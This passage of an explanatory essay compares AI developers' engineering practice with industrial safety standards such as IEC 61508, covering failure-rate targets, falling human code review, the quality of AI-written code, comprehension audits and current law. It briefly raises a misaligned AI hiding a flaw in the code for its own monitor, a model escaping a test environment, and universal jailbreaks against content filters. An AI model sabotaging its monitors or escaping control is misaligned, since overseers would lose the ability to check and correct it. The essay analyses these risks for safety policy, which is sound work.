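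For example, suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to be the first to build an AI that could kill everyone. The risk of extinction is 10 percent if the cautious company is first and 20 percent if the reckless one is, so the overall risk is 15 percent. New safeguards halve the cautious company's risk to 5 percent but slow the company down. If its chance of being first drops to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 15.5 percent. If the chance drops only to 40 percent, the overall risk falls to 14 percent.

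With these figures, the safeguards do harm only if the cautious company's chance of being first falls below one in three. Small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer, and nobody knows the real values. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* raises this problem for such side effects in general and questions whether anyone can weigh them against the benefits without making an arbitrary choice.

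The post describes the claim that caution slows companies down as perhaps the weakest premise, and acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Safeguards that take little time, such as checking that a test environment is closed before each run, would hardly change which company is ahead. For safeguards that take longer, the post calls for governments to make every company comply and for more spending on policy work, ideally without cutting research.

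Engineering can also make a slowdown more practical. If Christiano is right about model theft, engineers who secure model weights are doing some of the work a pause would require.

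## Do AI developers work to the standards of other dangerous industries?

Leading AI developers have not publicly committed to standards as strict as those for dangerous machinery. Standards for the emergency shut-off in a chemical plant limit how often it may fail, list methods its programmers should use, and require an independent assessor. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which rarely set a limit on how often a safeguard may fail. AI writes most of these developers' code, and evidence from other companies suggests that people check a shrinking share of AI-written code. As of late 2026, no law set rules for how these developers engineer their software.

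### What IEC 61508 asks for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and computer systems that keep equipment safe. It applies to each safety function, which is a single protective job such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. Engineers estimate how dangerous the equipment would be without the function and how much the function has to reduce that danger. They use these estimates to assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. The software company itemis stresses in its glossary that the level applies to each function, not to the whole system.

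Each level limits how often the function may fail. As Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains, the limit is a chance of failure per use for functions that act only when needed, and a rate per hour for those that run continuously:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
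| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the plant's owner will accept a burst tank no more than once in 50,000 years. The shut-off must then fail no more than once in 5,000 uses, which puts it at level 3.

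Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail because parts wear out at fairly predictable rates, but they can't do this for design mistakes in software. The standard therefore grades programming methods for each level, much as DO-178C grades its checks for aircraft software. For example, it recommends static analysis, in which a tool searches code for faults without running it, at level 1 and highly recommends it at the other levels. It highly recommends formal proof only at level 4. A team that omits a highly recommended method must justify the omission to the assessor. One independent person may assess a level 1 function, but at level 4 the assessor must be an independent organisation.

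### Level 3 and what AI developers publish

Here is level 3 beside the public practice of the leading AI companies:

| | IEC 61508, level 3 | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At most one failure in 1,000 uses | Dangerous abilities that trigger extra safeguards, usually with no permitted failure rate |
| Methods | A graded list, with reasons for any important omission | Whatever the company chooses |
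| Independent check | A separate department or an outside organisation assesses the function | Outsiders test some models, and two companies have promised evaluators wider access |

AI developers come closest to the standards of other dangerous industries in management. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that the certificates cover model development as well as products. The auditors check whether the company has management processes, but not whether its staff understand the software. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to models and documents but doesn't require access to the source code or the people who wrote it.

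The target failure rates are harder to compare. Failure is easy to define for a shut-off valve, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no complete specification, so nobody could assign it a level. Engineers could assign levels to the safeguards around the model, though. For example, "cut the model's network connection within one second of an alarm" is a safety function in the standard's sense. By the 3/*r* rule, engineers could show that this function met the basic limit for level 3 by running 3,000 realistic trials with no failures.

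The filters that block dangerous questions would do much worse. Even level 1 allows only one failure in ten, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. This comparison is a little unfair, because the standard's failure rates describe accidents rather than deliberate attacks, but people who intend to cause extinction would deliberately look for weaknesses in the filters.

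### Borrowed words and missing numbers

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its requirements. Khlaaf is the former OpenAI safety engineer who doubts that extinction claims are testable. The paper is mainly about military AI, but its argument applies more widely.

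AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment or limits on a model's abilities, rather than preventing harm in a particular use. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target that has already been set, but Google DeepMind used safety cases in its framework to set the target. In computer security, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

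The lack of numerical limits matters more than the disputed terminology, since a company could use every term correctly and still build something dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a proposed claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". The claim doesn't define catastrophe or give a permitted probability, so an assessor could neither confirm nor reject it.

They also object to who decides. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of AI killing everyone would put each person's risk at that limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is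 over 1 percent a year, more than a hundred times the limit. Society might well want a stricter limit for extinction, since Starr's figure was for deaths that leave other people alive.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they say that fear of extinction has helped to weaken standards. This may be true of companies that say they must build powerful AI before a rival does. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear extinction more than almost anyone, and they want far stricter limits than any engineering standard imposes.

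### The developers' answer

Developers reply that they have rules and are opening themselves to inspection. Their frameworks require extra safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and OpenAI has already paused training because of concerns of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. That would be a large step towards the assessor in IEC 61508, who examines how a system was built as well as how it behaves. However, a company can rewrite its own framework, which a valve manufacturer can't do with IEC 61508.

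AI developers' best defence is that no settled method exists for trained models. IEC 61508 offers little help, since its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the first. American banking regulators also left out generative AI when they revised their guidance on managing the risks of mathematical models in 2026, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

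This is a good reason not to assign a level to a model's weights, but not a good reason to treat the surrounding code less strictly than the code in a chemical plant. The software error that exposed Claude's reasoning to its reward function was an ordinary fault, and the standard's methods would have applied to it unchanged.

### Who writes the code, and who reads it?

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged (added to the main version of a program) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

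None of these companies has published figures on how closely people read the code, but another company has let researchers measure it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a business-software firm whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes to the code from January 2024 to April 2026:

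| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled, because the firm also had more developers. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so about nine times as many changes went without human review.

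Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and any long-term decline. These measures are also least informative about the code that matters most for extinction risk, because a fault in an isolated test environment might cause no trouble for years, until a model tried to escape.

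Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 64 percent fewer comments per line on changes that showed signs of AI use, and 54 percent fewer on other changes, than they wrote on changes in early 2024. The code may have needed less correction, but regular contributors were also submitting far more of it, with a median increase of 183 percent.

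### Is AI-written code worse?

Researchers disagree, partly because they measure different things. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions based on the same descriptions. Automatic tools found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI's Python and Java code. The human-written C code was worse than the AI's, with more of the dangerous memory mistakes.

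Most of the models in that comparison are now old. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 difficult tasks to the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and the tools flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. They chose tasks that tend to produce problems, so the rates would be lower for ordinary work, and not every warning is a real fault.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 changes that five AI assistants made to real projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5 and 14.8 percent of the changes introduced at least one problem. Almost nine in ten of these problems only made the code harder to maintain, but others were errors. In one Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program stayed broken for three weeks. Of the problems the team tracked, 22.7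 percent were still in the latest version of the code.

These figures don't show whether people would have done better, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) suggests they might not have. Developers undid changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 32 percent less often than changes by people. When someone fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. These results are fairly strong evidence that AI isn't producing large amounts of bad code, although the previous change to a file didn't necessarily cause the bug, and people may give AI the easier jobs.

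Even if AI makes no more mistakes per change than people do, a company that doubles its output will have twice as many mistakes to find and less human attention for each one.

Most serious accidents are caused by faults in the specification, and AI may do nothing to reduce these. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that people's specifications matter more as AI gets better at programming. If an AI misreads an ambiguous requirement, it can put the same mistake into the code, the tests and the documentation, and the program then passes every test. A human programmer might have asked what the requirement meant, and a separate tester might have read it differently. The argument is based more on reasoning than measurement, but it fits what happened with the 737 MAX.

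### Who may approve AI's work?

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, November 2026) sets out 35 guidelines drawn from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers. The researchers then asked 258 others at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to rate them. One guideline bars AI from certifying its own work, and 83 percent of those who gave an opinion on it wanted to adopt it. Another forbids AI to change critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own, and 86 percent wanted to adopt that.

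IEC 61508 has long required the same kind of independence. But the guidelines are advice, and nobody checks whether a company follows them. Some developers said they would comply by having a second AI review the first one's work. This is better than no review, but the two may make the same mistakes, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A misaligned AI that wrote the code for its own monitor might also hide a flaw where it expected another model to miss it.

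Bodkin and colleagues instead propose testing whether developers understand their own work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the team to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to stop developing that part and hold back anything that depended on it until someone understood it. American nuclear operators already have to pass examinations before they may run a reactor.

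A small number of these audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand a fraction *f* of its work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one example is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work were poorly understood, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding a case. If only 5 percent were, it would take 90 audits. Random audits would therefore be a poor way to find the one badly understood piece of code that lets a model escape, so auditors would have to deliberately choose the most dangerous parts. No AI company has tried the method yet, and understanding a program doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

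### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any risks that could affect society as a whole, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice. The Act lets developers choose their programming methods and does not set a maximum failure rate.

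The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure, come closer to an engineering standard. They require a quality-management system that covers design, verification and testing, and human overseers who can understand the AI's abilities and limits. But a chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. The EU has also postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

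California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The framework has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the act doesn't specify which ones. A company could choose IEC 61508 for the code around its models, or only a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

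An Illinois act of 2026 adds audits of AI developers from 2028. The audits' effect will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check a company against its own framework, the company can comply easily by keeping its promises vague.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

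None of these measures sets a standard for software engineering itself. Such a standard wouldn't have to be a law. IEC 61508 isn't one, but it gained force when regulators and customers began to treat it as the measure of good practice. The audits and published frameworks could give an AI standard similar force, but first somebody has to write one that specifies how the code around a dangerous model should be built and how often each safeguard may fail.
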